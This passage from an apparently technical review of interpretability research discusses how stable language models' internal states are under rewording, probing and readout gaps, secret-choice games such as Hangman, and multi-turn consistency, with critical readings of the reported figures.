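The evidence for different reasoning is indirect, because the study does not identify the procedure any model uses. Layers near the output prepare words from different vocabularies, which could reduce CKA even between models that reason similarly. The size of the gap also depends on how the layers are grouped, since another comparison in the paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

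Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correct answers predicted another's with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers. They conclude that the models encode this information but barely use it. But the probe was only slightly more accurate than guessing, so the intervention may have removed very little information.

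Mathematics was an exception to the pattern. The models were more alike on maths problems that most of them solved (CKA 0.89) than on those that most failed (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so successful models must use similar ones. The networks that add modulo 59 give reason to doubt this, because even that task can be done either by multiplying or by taking midpoints, and a CKA of 0.89 does not show whether two models use the same method.

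## Correct answers whose internal states shift with the wording

The comparisons between language models above do not show how stable a single model's activations are when only the wording of a question changes. Researchers usually test stability through behaviour, by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 language models, using two factual and two mathematical tests. They filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning, and made each model always pick its highest-scoring next word so that chance played no part in the answers.

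Average accuracy usually changed by 5 percentage points or less, but results on individual questions changed much more. The small model Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy on a test of popular misconceptions whether the researchers scored the original questions or the majority result across wordings. Yet the two results (right, wrong or no attempt) differed for 23 per cent of the questions. In the worst case, 47 per cent of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results.

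Faghih and colleagues treat one correct answer among a question's paraphrases as a sign that the model has the knowledge but does not always retrieve it. This criterion is generous, because the share of questions with at least one correct answer can only rise as paraphrases are added, and some of those answers will be lucky guesses. When the model answers every paraphrase correctly, its internal state might still vary a great deal, but the test cannot detect this.

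### One fact, many questions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, examined internal states directly. Their benchmark, EpiStableBench, contains 2,592 facts of 21 kinds, such as a person's native language, and 1,819 mathematical problems. Each of these 4,411 items has one fixed answer, an original question, and variants that change the phrasing, format, surrounding context or language, for a total of 76,766 queries. Twenty people checked that the variants kept the meaning.

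The researchers ran every query through 16 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Gemma-3 and Llama families. They recorded the internal state in each of the last quarter of the layers, at the final token (a word or part of one) of the question, just before the model began its answer. They used a linear map called J-Lens to put the states from different layers into a common space. For each item and layer, they then averaged the states within each condition, which gave one point for the original wording, one for paraphrases, and so on.

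When the question asks for a fact, this point comes immediately before the answer. The models solved mathematical problems in written steps, and there the point comes before any of the working, so it is less clear that the measured state supports the final answer.

### Measuring how far a state moves

*Latent state stability* (LSS) compares the movement of one item with the usual distance between different items. Let vₐ be the item's average state for the original question and vₜ its average state under condition t. The calculation has three steps:

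1. Find a map A(v) = sRv + b that brings the other items' states under condition t as close as possible to their original states. Here s changes the scale, R rotates or reflects, and b shifts. Fitting the map without the item under test prevents it from being tailored to that item.
2. Apply the map to the item and divide the remaining distance by β, the median distance between different items of the same kind in their original wording:
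   dₜ = ‖A(vₜ) − vₐ‖ / β
3. Take the median of dₜ over the conditions and average it over the layers. If the result is D, then LSS = 1 / (1 + D).

An item scores 1 if its state returns exactly to its original position, and 0.5 if its state moves as far as the typical distance between two different items.

In the lift network, for example, each floor is an item, "up" and "down" are the original wording, and "climb" and "descend" are a paraphrase. The original states run from (0, 0.3) for the ground floor to (5, 0.3) for the top. If the paraphrase moves every floor's second coordinate to 1.7, and also moves floor 2's first coordinate from 2.0 to 2.5, the map fitted on the other five floors subtracts 1.4 from the second coordinate. This takes floor 2 from (2.5, 1.7) to (2.5, 0.3), 0.5 from its original position. The median distance between two floors is 2, so d = 0.5/2 = 0.25 and LSS = 1/1.25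 = 0.80. Without the map, the distance would be about 1.49 and the score 0.57.

With four conditions, the median does not reflect a large movement in only one of them. If d is 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 1.5, the median is 0.30 and LSS is 0.77. Replacing 1.5 with 0.4 leaves the score unchanged. An item whose internal state moves a lot only when the question is in another language may therefore look stable.

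*Knowledge topology stability* (KTS) concerns a whole group of items, such as all the facts about native languages. For every pair of items in the group, the researchers measure the distance between their states under one condition, using the angle between them as seen from the group's centre. They do the same under another condition and check whether the pairs keep the same order from closest to furthest. The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

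ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and δ is the difference between a pair's ranks under the two conditions (this form assumes no ties). KTS is the average of ρ over pairs of conditions and layers.

Suppose three items have distances of 1.0, 1.5 and 1.9 under one condition and 1.5, 1.0 and 1.9 under the other. The first two swap ranks, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2/(3 × 8) = 0.5. The real calculation requires at least 100 shared items. KTS is calculated for the group as a whole, so it cannot show which fact has moved.

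### Size, accuracy and stability

The table gives each model's average LSS over facts and mathematics, with its accuracy in brackets.

| Family and sizes, in billions of parameters | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.475 (69.6%) | 0.516 (75.6%) | 0.545 (78.4%) | 0.480 (81.1%) |
| OLMo-2: 1, 7, 13, 32 | 0.431 (41.9%) | 0.542 (65.9%) | 0.606 (70.9%) | 0.532 (75.5%) |
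| Gemma-3: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 0.585 (33.8%) | 0.677 (55.4%) | 0.650 (69.7%) | 0.684 (71.6%) |
| Llama: 1, 3, 8, 70 | 0.538 (34.2%) | 0.617 (49.9%) | 0.646 (56.5%) | 0.666 (77.8%) |

Accuracy rises with model size in every family, but LSS rises at every step only in the Llama family. The largest Qwen and OLMo models are less stable than the next size down, and their KTS is also lower.

Stable internal states also do not show that a model knows the answer. On mathematics, the smallest Gemma model answered 2.2 per cent of the queries correctly with an LSS of 0.684, while the largest Qwen model answered 75.6 per cent correctly with an LSS of 0.565. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a stable representation of something false.

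Comparisons between models depend heavily on how the researchers process the states. When they used raw states instead of J-Lens, their ranking of models by LSS had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original. When they left out the division by β, the correlation was 0.23. The ranking of items changed less with raw states, with a correlation of 0.82, so LSS is more reliable for comparing facts within a model than for comparing models.

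In behavioural tests, by contrast, Faghih and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent results across paraphrases. They tested six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The two studies used different models and variants, so they do not directly conflict. As models get larger, their outputs may well become more consistent while the geometry of their internal states does not.

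### Which correct answers survive a new wording

For their main result, Shi and colleagues took items that a model had answered correctly in the original wording. They held out one kind of variant at a time, calculated stability from the others, and measured accuracy on the held-out kind. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, items with stable states stayed correct 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.3 per cent for items with unstable states. The figures were 90.1 per cent for the group with high KTS and 65.8 per cent for the group with low KTS.

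The difference is substantial, but even the unstable items usually stayed correct. The KTS result also has an alternative explanation, because the groups are different kinds of fact. If a model has learned facts about countries better than facts about television networks, the country facts may have both a steadier arrangement and more reliable answers.

Most of the movement between wordings was common to all items. The alignment step removed 93.2 to 95.8 per cent of the squared displacement. Asking a question in French, for example, may move every state in roughly the same way, much as "climb" moves every floor's second coordinate. A study that measured only the raw distance between states would have counted this shared movement as instability.

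The small displacement that remains is more informative, but it carries only a little information about answers. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether an answer would change, based on the model, the kind of fact and the condition. Adding the remaining displacement raised the classifier's AUROC by 1.20 points out of 100. AUROC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen case where the answer changed as more likely to change than one where it did not, and guessing gives 50. When the researchers aligned the states using the map for the wrong condition, the gain was 0.11 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

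LSS also responded to meaning. Replacing a fact with another of the same kind and similar length changed the score by 0.44 to 0.47, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 for changes that kept the meaning.

None of this shows that an unstable state causes a wrong answer. A fact's rarity in the training data might cause both a poorly defined state and an unreliable answer. The paper's examples don't establish causation either. When the researchers asked the question about the television series *Zoey 101* in another language, one model's answer changed from Nickelodeon to MTV, and its internal state moved towards the states for items associated with MTV. The researchers chose such cases after seeing the errors.

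They did carry out one intervention, a form of activation patching. While a model processed a reworded question, they replaced its state at one layer with the state from the original question. Patching in the final quarter of the layers recovered the correct answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when the replacement state came from a question about a different fact of the same kind. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the way through the network, the two figures were 38 and 36 per cent.

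So the late states carry information about the particular fact, and the model uses it. But replacing an entire state so close to the output transfers nearly everything that determines the answer, including parts that LSS does not measure. A more direct test would add only the leftover displacement to the state of a stable item and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Whether more questions would find the same items

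Calculating LSS requires running the model on many versions of each question. Letting the model answer them takes little extra effort, and a researcher can then spot disagreement between the answers without an answer key. The internal measure is therefore worth calculating only if it reveals something that the answers do not.

An appendix compares predictors of failure under conditions held out from the calculation, starting with a "strong output baseline" and then adding internal measures.

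| Predictor | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Output baseline | 59.93 | 71.50 |
| Baseline and CKA | 60.33 | 71.66 |
| Baseline and LSS | 61.02 | 71.69 |
| Baseline and KTS | 61.49 | 72.62 |
| Baseline, LSS and KTS | 61.54 | 73.33 |

The figures are AUROC on a 100-point scale. For the larger model, adding LSS alone improves on prediction from the outputs by 0.19 points, about the same as adding CKA, the similarity measure used in the comparison of 16 language models. Adding both LSS and KTS improves it by 1.83 points. Most of that gain appears when KTS is added, and KTS describes kinds of fact rather than individual items.

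So questioning alone would probably have found many of the same weak items, but the paper does not settle this, and it does not specify which features of the outputs its baseline includes. The most useful comparison would be a simple baseline that predicts the result on a held-out variant from how often the model answered the other variants correctly. If LSS still separated items for which the model had answered every other variant correctly, it would have found a weakness that the behavioural test missed.

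### LatentDPO

Shi and colleagues also put stability to practical use in LatentDPO, a method for *knowledge editing*, which changes a particular fact in a trained model without retraining the whole model. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, a way of training a system to favour the better of two options.

LatentDPO builds on an existing editor. ROME changes weights to edit one fact at a time, MEMIT edits many facts together, and SAKE edits by steering activations. For each fact, the researchers prepare two options, the editor's ordinary result and the same result with a correction. The correction is a direction fitted on 100 prompts about the fact. The program adds it to the final state whenever a new prompt is close enough in meaning. LatentDPO then trains a small linear classifier to choose between the two options, without retraining the language model.

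The preferred option in training depends on success and stability. Let A₀ and A₁ be 1 if the ordinary and corrected edits succeed on the main prompt, and 0 otherwise. Let q_L and q_K be the fact's percentile ranks, from 0 to 1, on simplified versions of LSS and KTS. The advantage of the corrected edit works out as

R₁ − R₀ = 0.7(A₁ − A₀) + 0.3(q_L + q_K − 1).

The second term is at most 0.3, so it cannot outweigh a difference in success. Stability determines the preference only when both options succeed or both fail.

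Tests on 1,998 edits used two older models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA 2-7B. The table shows the results for LLaMA 2-7B. Generality is success on paraphrases, and specificity is the share of related facts that the edit correctly leaves unchanged.

| Editor | Success on the main prompt | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.90% | 67.37% | 93.87% |
| ROME with LatentDPO | 99.90% | 75.75% | 93.33% |
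| MEMIT | 76.08% | 54.23% | 74.40% |
| MEMIT with LatentDPO | 90.79% | 69.17% | 73.52% |
| SAKE | 96.70% | 80.73% | 84.67% |
| SAKE with LatentDPO | 97.70% | 88.44% | 83.71% |

On both models, generality rose by 7 to 16 points and specificity fell by 0.3 to 1.1 points. That is a good trade-off, but it is hard to attribute to stability. Shi and colleagues compare against the editor alone, not against an editor that always applies the correction, so the correction itself could account for most of the gain. They also don't report whether the edited facts have steadier states, and they leave training a model for stability to future work.

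### A secret that appears nowhere in the conversation

A model's answer to a factual question can be checked against the correct answer. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which the model has to make its own choice and stick to it. They gave one language model a list of ten numbers or ten things and told it to pick one secretly. A second model then tried to identify the choice by asking yes-or-no questions.

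After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy only, asked the first model for the list position (0 to 9) of its secret. They recorded how often the position changed from one turn to the next, and had another language model check the main game for contradictions.

The next table shows the share of turns with a change and the share of games with a contradiction. "Reasoning" marks versions that generate intermediate reasoning before they answer.

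| Model | Numbers: secret changed | Numbers: contradictions | Things: secret changed | Things: contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4% | 42.9% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 28.6% | 0.0% | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38.5% | 81.0% | 37.7% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1, reasoning | 54.3% | 28.6% | 27.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 2.9% |
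| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71.2% | 0.0% | 33.4% | 2.4% |

The secret GPT-4o named changed in 43 per cent of turns, but an evaluator who read only the main game would have missed this because GPT-4o never contradicted itself there. Luo and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to 0 wherever the provider allowed it, so sampling does not explain GPT-4o's changes. They conclude that the models lack stable internal beliefs.

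They use "probe" to mean the side question, which is another prompt that produces another output, rather than a classifier trained on activations. Their measure of gradual change also comes from the output, since it uses the model's probabilities for the ten positions. The study therefore does not measure any internal state.

A model may answer questions about a choice it never made. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes how this could happen in a game of twenty questions. The model can make each answer fit the previous ones without settling on an object at the start, then name any object that still fits when the player gives up.

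Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, applies the point to Luo's experiment and calls the mistake *deferred commitment*, treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. Suppose a model plays the same game many times, with no randomness until it samples its answer to the final question. It may name 7 in one game and 3 in another. Its internal state was identical in all the games until that question, so it cannot have already held a different secret number in each. The final question also changes the state, because the model processes the question before answering.

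Shkolnikov suggests that evidence from activations could reveal a hidden choice, and does not argue that language models are unable to store one. In principle, a model's later computation can use the states from earlier words, as the taxi model did with its earlier positions. A researcher could try to decode a choice right after the opening instruction, edit it, and check whether the later replies changed to match. Luo and colleagues' results are equally consistent with a choice that drifts and with no choice at all.

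Their attempted remedy gives more reason to doubt that the side question reveals the state behind the replies. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its probabilities for the ten positions close to those at the start of the game. The share of turns with a change fell from 36.8 to 14.0 per cent, but contradictions still occurred in every game. Ordinary training on the answers to the side question cut contradictions from 100 to 14.3 per cent of games but barely reduced the changes. If a single stored choice guided both kinds of answer, one would expect them to improve together.

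### Memory or disorder?

Chat systems often discard a model's private reasoning after each reply, so even a model that wrote down its secret word while reasoning would lose it by the next turn. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that this makes the task impossible. If two words both fit the conversation so far, some question has a different correct answer for each. A system that sees only the public conversation will answer that question the same way whichever word is the secret, so it must be wrong for one of them.

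The proof has a gap if the system may choose its own word. A model that always picked "jazz" after a given opening message could play perfectly with no memory, by working out the same choice again at every turn. The argument holds if the secret varies between games with identical conversations.

The experiment is more persuasive than the theorem. After four turns of Hangman, Baldelli and colleagues made copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed in the first copy and rejected the rest. Four models passed 2 to 12 per cent of the time when they saw only the public conversation, and 82 to 98 per cent of the time when they also saw their private reasoning.

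The weights were the same in both conditions, so most of the failures at Hangman came from having nowhere to keep the word, not from an inability to use it consistently. In a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, keeping the reasoning helped less reliably, and one model still passed only 16 per cent of the time.

A different behavioural test needs no such copies of a game in progress. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate runs, they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 runs for each number. If a model picks a number before the question and answers honestly, the probability of "yes" to the number i is the probability that it picked i. The ten probabilities must therefore add up to 1:

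P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For most of the 17 models, the total was close to 0. A model that had picked one of the ten numbers could not correctly answer "no" to all of them, although each "no" is plausible on its own because any one number is probably wrong. A total near 1 doesn't prove that a model picked a number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

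Huang and colleagues also ran long guessing games with questions such as whether the secret object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average before its answers ruled out every object, and only 13.5 per cent of its games reached 250 questions without a contradiction. The researchers attribute this to the model not having secretly chosen an object. But when they told the model the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games. The model did not have to remember the object in those games, so faulty comparisons must explain many of the failures.

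### What single questions miss

Repeating a prompt and comparing the answers is the simplest consistency test, but it is a poor guide to how a model behaves once its earlier answers become part of the conversation. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) tested 26 models on Korean-language scenarios in which students face decisions. They repeated identical prompts, and separately gave each model its own previous answer as context for the same decision. With that context, models reversed their decision in 1 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some models that gave very similar answers across repetitions also reversed themselves often.

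Lee and Park then required the models to sort the information into facts, assumptions and emotional signals before deciding. In the newer models, this reduced reversals from 38.5 to 6.9 per cent. The prompt changed the reversal rate without changing any weights, so the rate depends on the instructions as well as the model. The rate also does not measure whether the decisions were good.

In the most controlled comparison, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 414 tasks in tool use, programming, database queries and mathematics, with each task either in one message or spread over several turns. In some conversations the user clarified a detail, or proposed a change and then withdrew or confirmed it. For example, a user buying four bags might suggest two instead and then decide to keep four.

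| How the model receives the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One message | 91.7% |
| One message, with a change proposed and withdrawn | 84.2% |
| Several turns | 55.4% |
| Several turns, with a clarification that changes nothing | 51.0% |
| Several turns, with a change proposed and confirmed | 49.9% |
| Several turns, with a change proposed and withdrawn | 47.4% |

Paraphrasing the single-message versions would not have revealed the 36-point drop, because the whole task would still have been in one message. The size of the drop varies widely. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96 to 93 per cent on programming, but from 94 to 43 per cent on database queries. Sonnet 5 scored 88 per cent on programming over several turns and 58 per cent after clarifications that left the task unchanged.

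Many of the new errors after a withdrawn change contained the withdrawn detail, such as a price for two bags when the order was still for four. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in force. The outputs fit that explanation, but they would look the same if a model correctly represented the order as four bags and the number two interfered only when it computed the answer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to read the current order from the activations after the withdrawal, then edit that representation to see whether the price changed to match.

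## Models that represent a fact and answer as if they did not

The wrong price for the four bags may reflect a readout gap, a difference between what a model represents and what it answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for such gaps by comparing what probes could decode from language models with the models' answers. Laubrock also measured how the gap changes with *post-training*, which turns a network that continues text into a chat assistant.

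### From text to representation to answer

Laubrock borrows a model of human judgement from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. People often have to judge something they cannot observe, such as whether a student wrote an essay alone, from cues they can observe. They fail if the essay offers no useful cues or if they rely on the wrong ones. Researchers can only infer which cues a person used from that person's judgements, but they can record every internal state of a language model. Laubrock therefore divides a model's judgement into two steps. The model first encodes the text in its activations, and the readout then turns those activations into an answer.

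The layout of a prompt partly separates these steps. A transformer computes a state in each layer for every position in the prompt, and each state can depend on earlier positions but not later ones. The model produces its answer at the last position. If the question comes after the text, the text's states cannot depend on the question, and information about the text has to reach the answer through the positions after the text.

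### Why a bias cannot turn a judgement upside down

*Signal detection theory* separates a judge's sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart, from the threshold at which the judge switches from one answer to the other. Suppose a model's preference for calling a text AI-written is a score, and the model answers "AI" when the score is above 0. Two AI texts score −1 and −2, and two human texts score −3 and −4. The model calls all four human, so half its answers are wrong, even though both AI texts score higher than both human texts. Moving the threshold to −2.5 would make all four answers correct.

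If the numbers are swapped, so that the AI texts get −3 and −4 and the human texts get −1 and −2, the model still calls all four texts human and gets half of them right. But no threshold does better than that, and a threshold of −2.5 makes every answer wrong. A bias raises or lowers all the numbers together without changing their order, so if the model's preference for "AI" is regularly stronger for human texts than for AI texts, the fault is in the evidence behind its answers.

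Laubrock measures sensitivity as

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC).

AUROC here is the chance that the model's preference for "AI" is higher for an AI text than for a human text, and z converts that probability into a position on the standard bell curve. An AUROC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1, guessing gives 0, and an AUROC of 0.24 gives about −1.

A pilot study with commercial models found both patterns. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote short German chat messages, and four models, including these two, judged whether those messages and others by students were AI-written. None of the four identified more than 16 per cent of the AI-written messages. Yet Opus's confidence ratings ranked the messages fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so its main problem was the threshold it used. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34, so changing its threshold would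 not have fixed its judgements.

### Judging who wrote a text

The main experiments used six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. The models judged 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries, all in German and with human and AI versions. Laubrock kept each human text and its AI counterparts together when splitting the data, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a topic.

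The table gives d′ for the answers before and after post-training, using the same plain prompt.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
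| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
| *Median probe* | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

The probes separated the texts well in every model, while many of the answers were near or below chance. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average across families. This depended a good deal on the wording of the prompt, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts that Laubrock tried. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts. A negative d′ here describes the preferences behind the answers and does not mean that a large number of answers were wrong.

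Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI authorship. This was backwards in the chats, because the AI messages relied more on verbs than the students' did. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose as formal and elaborate.

The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because each probe learned from labelled texts of the same kind, while the models had to apply some general notion of AI writing. The useful cues differ between kinds of text. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chats, the median d′ in the Gemma models was −0.46. A model can therefore score below chance by using cues that hold for other kinds of text, without reversing a correct representation of who wrote the text. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt reliably improved the chat judgements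 in 8 of 11 conditions, so part of the failure lay in how the models matched cues to answers. But the post-trained models still did worse than their base versions in all five comparisons.

### Post-training that repaired the answers

The second task used 748 publicly available pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The highest d′ measurable with this many pairs is 4.54.

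| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

A probe could decode the truth of the statements from every base model, but four of the six answered poorly, and post-training largely repaired their answers. (The two Gemma base models rarely produced either "True" or "False", so their figures are less certain.)

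Laubrock trained another probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated ones, where it scored −1.28 in the base version of OLMo 2 and −1.43 in that of Apertus. It seems to have detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". The base models' answers may have followed the same association, but Laubrock did not check this statement by statement. After *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, probes trained the same way scored 0.69 and 3.05.

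The training data may explain why the two tasks gave different results. A search of the fine-tuning conversations for OLMo 2 and Apertus found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true or false, and none to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. This fits the results but doesn't show which examples caused them.

### Combining two versions of one model

*Model stitching* joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. It needs no adapter here because the base and fine-tuned versions started from the same weights and remain compatible. If fine-tuning had changed only the last stages of answering, a stitched model's performance would depend on which version supplied its upper layers.

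On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base version and the rest from the fine-tuned version scored 0.59. A hybrid with the first 8 from the fine-tuned version and the rest from the base version scored −0.50. The early layers clearly matter, but both hybrids scored outside the range of the two originals, so combining layers from different versions has effects of its own. Hybrids scored close to the originals on a task where fine-tuning had barely changed performance. However, scores on that task were far from chance, and judgements near chance may be easier to disturb. For the negated statements, layers 9 to 16 mattered most.

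Laubrock also used activation patching to copy states from one version into the other at chosen positions in the prompt. At layer 16, swapping the states of the textbook summary changed almost nothing. Swapping the states after the summary, where the question appears, moved the base Apertus from 0.43 to −0.42 and the fine-tuned one from −0.04 to 0.41. In lower layers, the states of the summary carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2.

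The results for negated statements were less clear-cut. In OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's states for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82 per cent of the repair, and the base model's own upper layers then processed those states correctly. So fine-tuning had changed how this model encodes a negated statement. In Apertus, the statement's states transferred at most 23 per cent, while the states at positions after the statement transferred 96 per cent by layer 10. A probe at the last position was perfect in both base models, even though much of the fault in OLMo 2 lay before the readout. The probe's success therefore did not establish that the readout alone was at fault.

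### Two thousand labelled examples

Laubrock tested whether training data can set the direction of a readout by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs also included 1,994 judgements of German news texts, labelled with correct authorship, random authorship, or the answer to an unrelated question about the topic. The table gives d′ for the authorship answers.

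| Test texts | Nothing added | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news sources | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Correct labels helped a great deal on news and textbooks but made the chat judgements worse than chance. An evaluator who tested only on news would have found the detector nearly perfect.

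The training had not erased the information about who wrote the chats, since a probe still decoded it with a d′ of 1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model. Laubrock suspected that the model now classified chats by whatever distinguishes AI from human news. To check, Laubrock fitted a probe on news in the base model and scored all 300 chats with it. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the newly trained model's answers and 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels. Classifiers that used only word or character counts from the same news texts correlated less strongly, at 0.32 and 0.43. So the new answers seem to follow features that the base model already had.

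This shows that a small amount of training can redirect a readout. It does not explain why OLMo 2's official fine-tuning made its authorship judgements worse, because the run with nothing added did not reproduce that decline.

### What a successful probe may have found

All of this depends on inferring that a model represents a fact because a probe can decode it. Hewitt and Liang questioned that inference in 2019 and proposed *control tasks*. Suppose a probe sorts words into categories such as nouns and verbs. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets an arbitrary label, so "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 1. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. If it does almost as well on them as on the real categories, its success may owe more to its own capacity than to the model. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) summarises their rule as requiring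 a good probe to score high on the real task and low on the control task.

Researchers also use simpler checks, such as shuffling the labels or training the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights, as in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared its probe for whether a model is being tested with random directions, which stayed near chance. A probe could pass all of these checks by relying on the wording of the prompt.

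A text-only baseline shows how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the words of the input alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common version, in which researchers train the same kind of classifier as the probe on weighted word counts instead of activations. The choice of baseline can change how much the activations appear to add. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best probe was 63.6 per cent accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description expressed. Guessing gives 10 per cent and shuffled labels gave 10.6, but word counts alone reached 54.6, so the activations added only nine percentage points.

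Laubrock's authorship probes did not pass this test. Word counts separated the chats with a d′ of 1.73, better than the median probe, and were nearly perfect on the other two collections. The models still failed to use available cues in their answers, but those cues were ordinary vocabulary and style, so the probes are not evidence of a deeper representation of authorship. The truth of a negated statement is a stronger case, because counting words should not reveal which country a city is in.

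A model may still represent a property when a baseline predicts it from the prompt better than a probe does from the model's activations. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so they cannot contain information about the prompt that the prompt lacks. Comparing the two predictions therefore tests whether the model has made the property easier to read than it was in the prompt.

### A probe that lost to its baseline

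Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a model represents the option it is about to reject. Gemma 4 31B read rules describing two routes through a set of states and chose the first step of the better route. Sion used a probe just before the answer to identify which of six candidates was the second state on the other route. The prompts came in pairs that differed in that route, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe was right for both prompts. The probe succeeded for 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs, slightly below the 2.8 per cent expected from guessing. A baseline using seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded for 19.5 per cent.

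The probe's failure was weak evidence about Gemma. Sion found that the probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, because it represented the candidates by fixed embeddings that ignored context. A revised probe used the model's state as the model processed each candidate, and accuracy rose to 68.8 per cent. But only two states lay at that depth, one on each route. A control that identified the state on the chosen route and then picked the other one reached 81.8 per cent, so the revised probe might have learned nothing specific to the rejected route.

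Sion then built pairs in which the model's choice and its states for the candidates stayed identical while the correct answer switched. Any decoder that uses only the choice and those states must give the same answer both times, so it can be right only half the time. The new probe scored 52.1 per cent, indistinguishable from guessing. Separate checks had shown that it could read the chosen route, so this null result is stronger evidence than the first, but it applies only to this probe and this arrangement of the prompt. When the differing rules came before the candidates, accuracy was 70.3 per cent.

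### Present but perhaps unused

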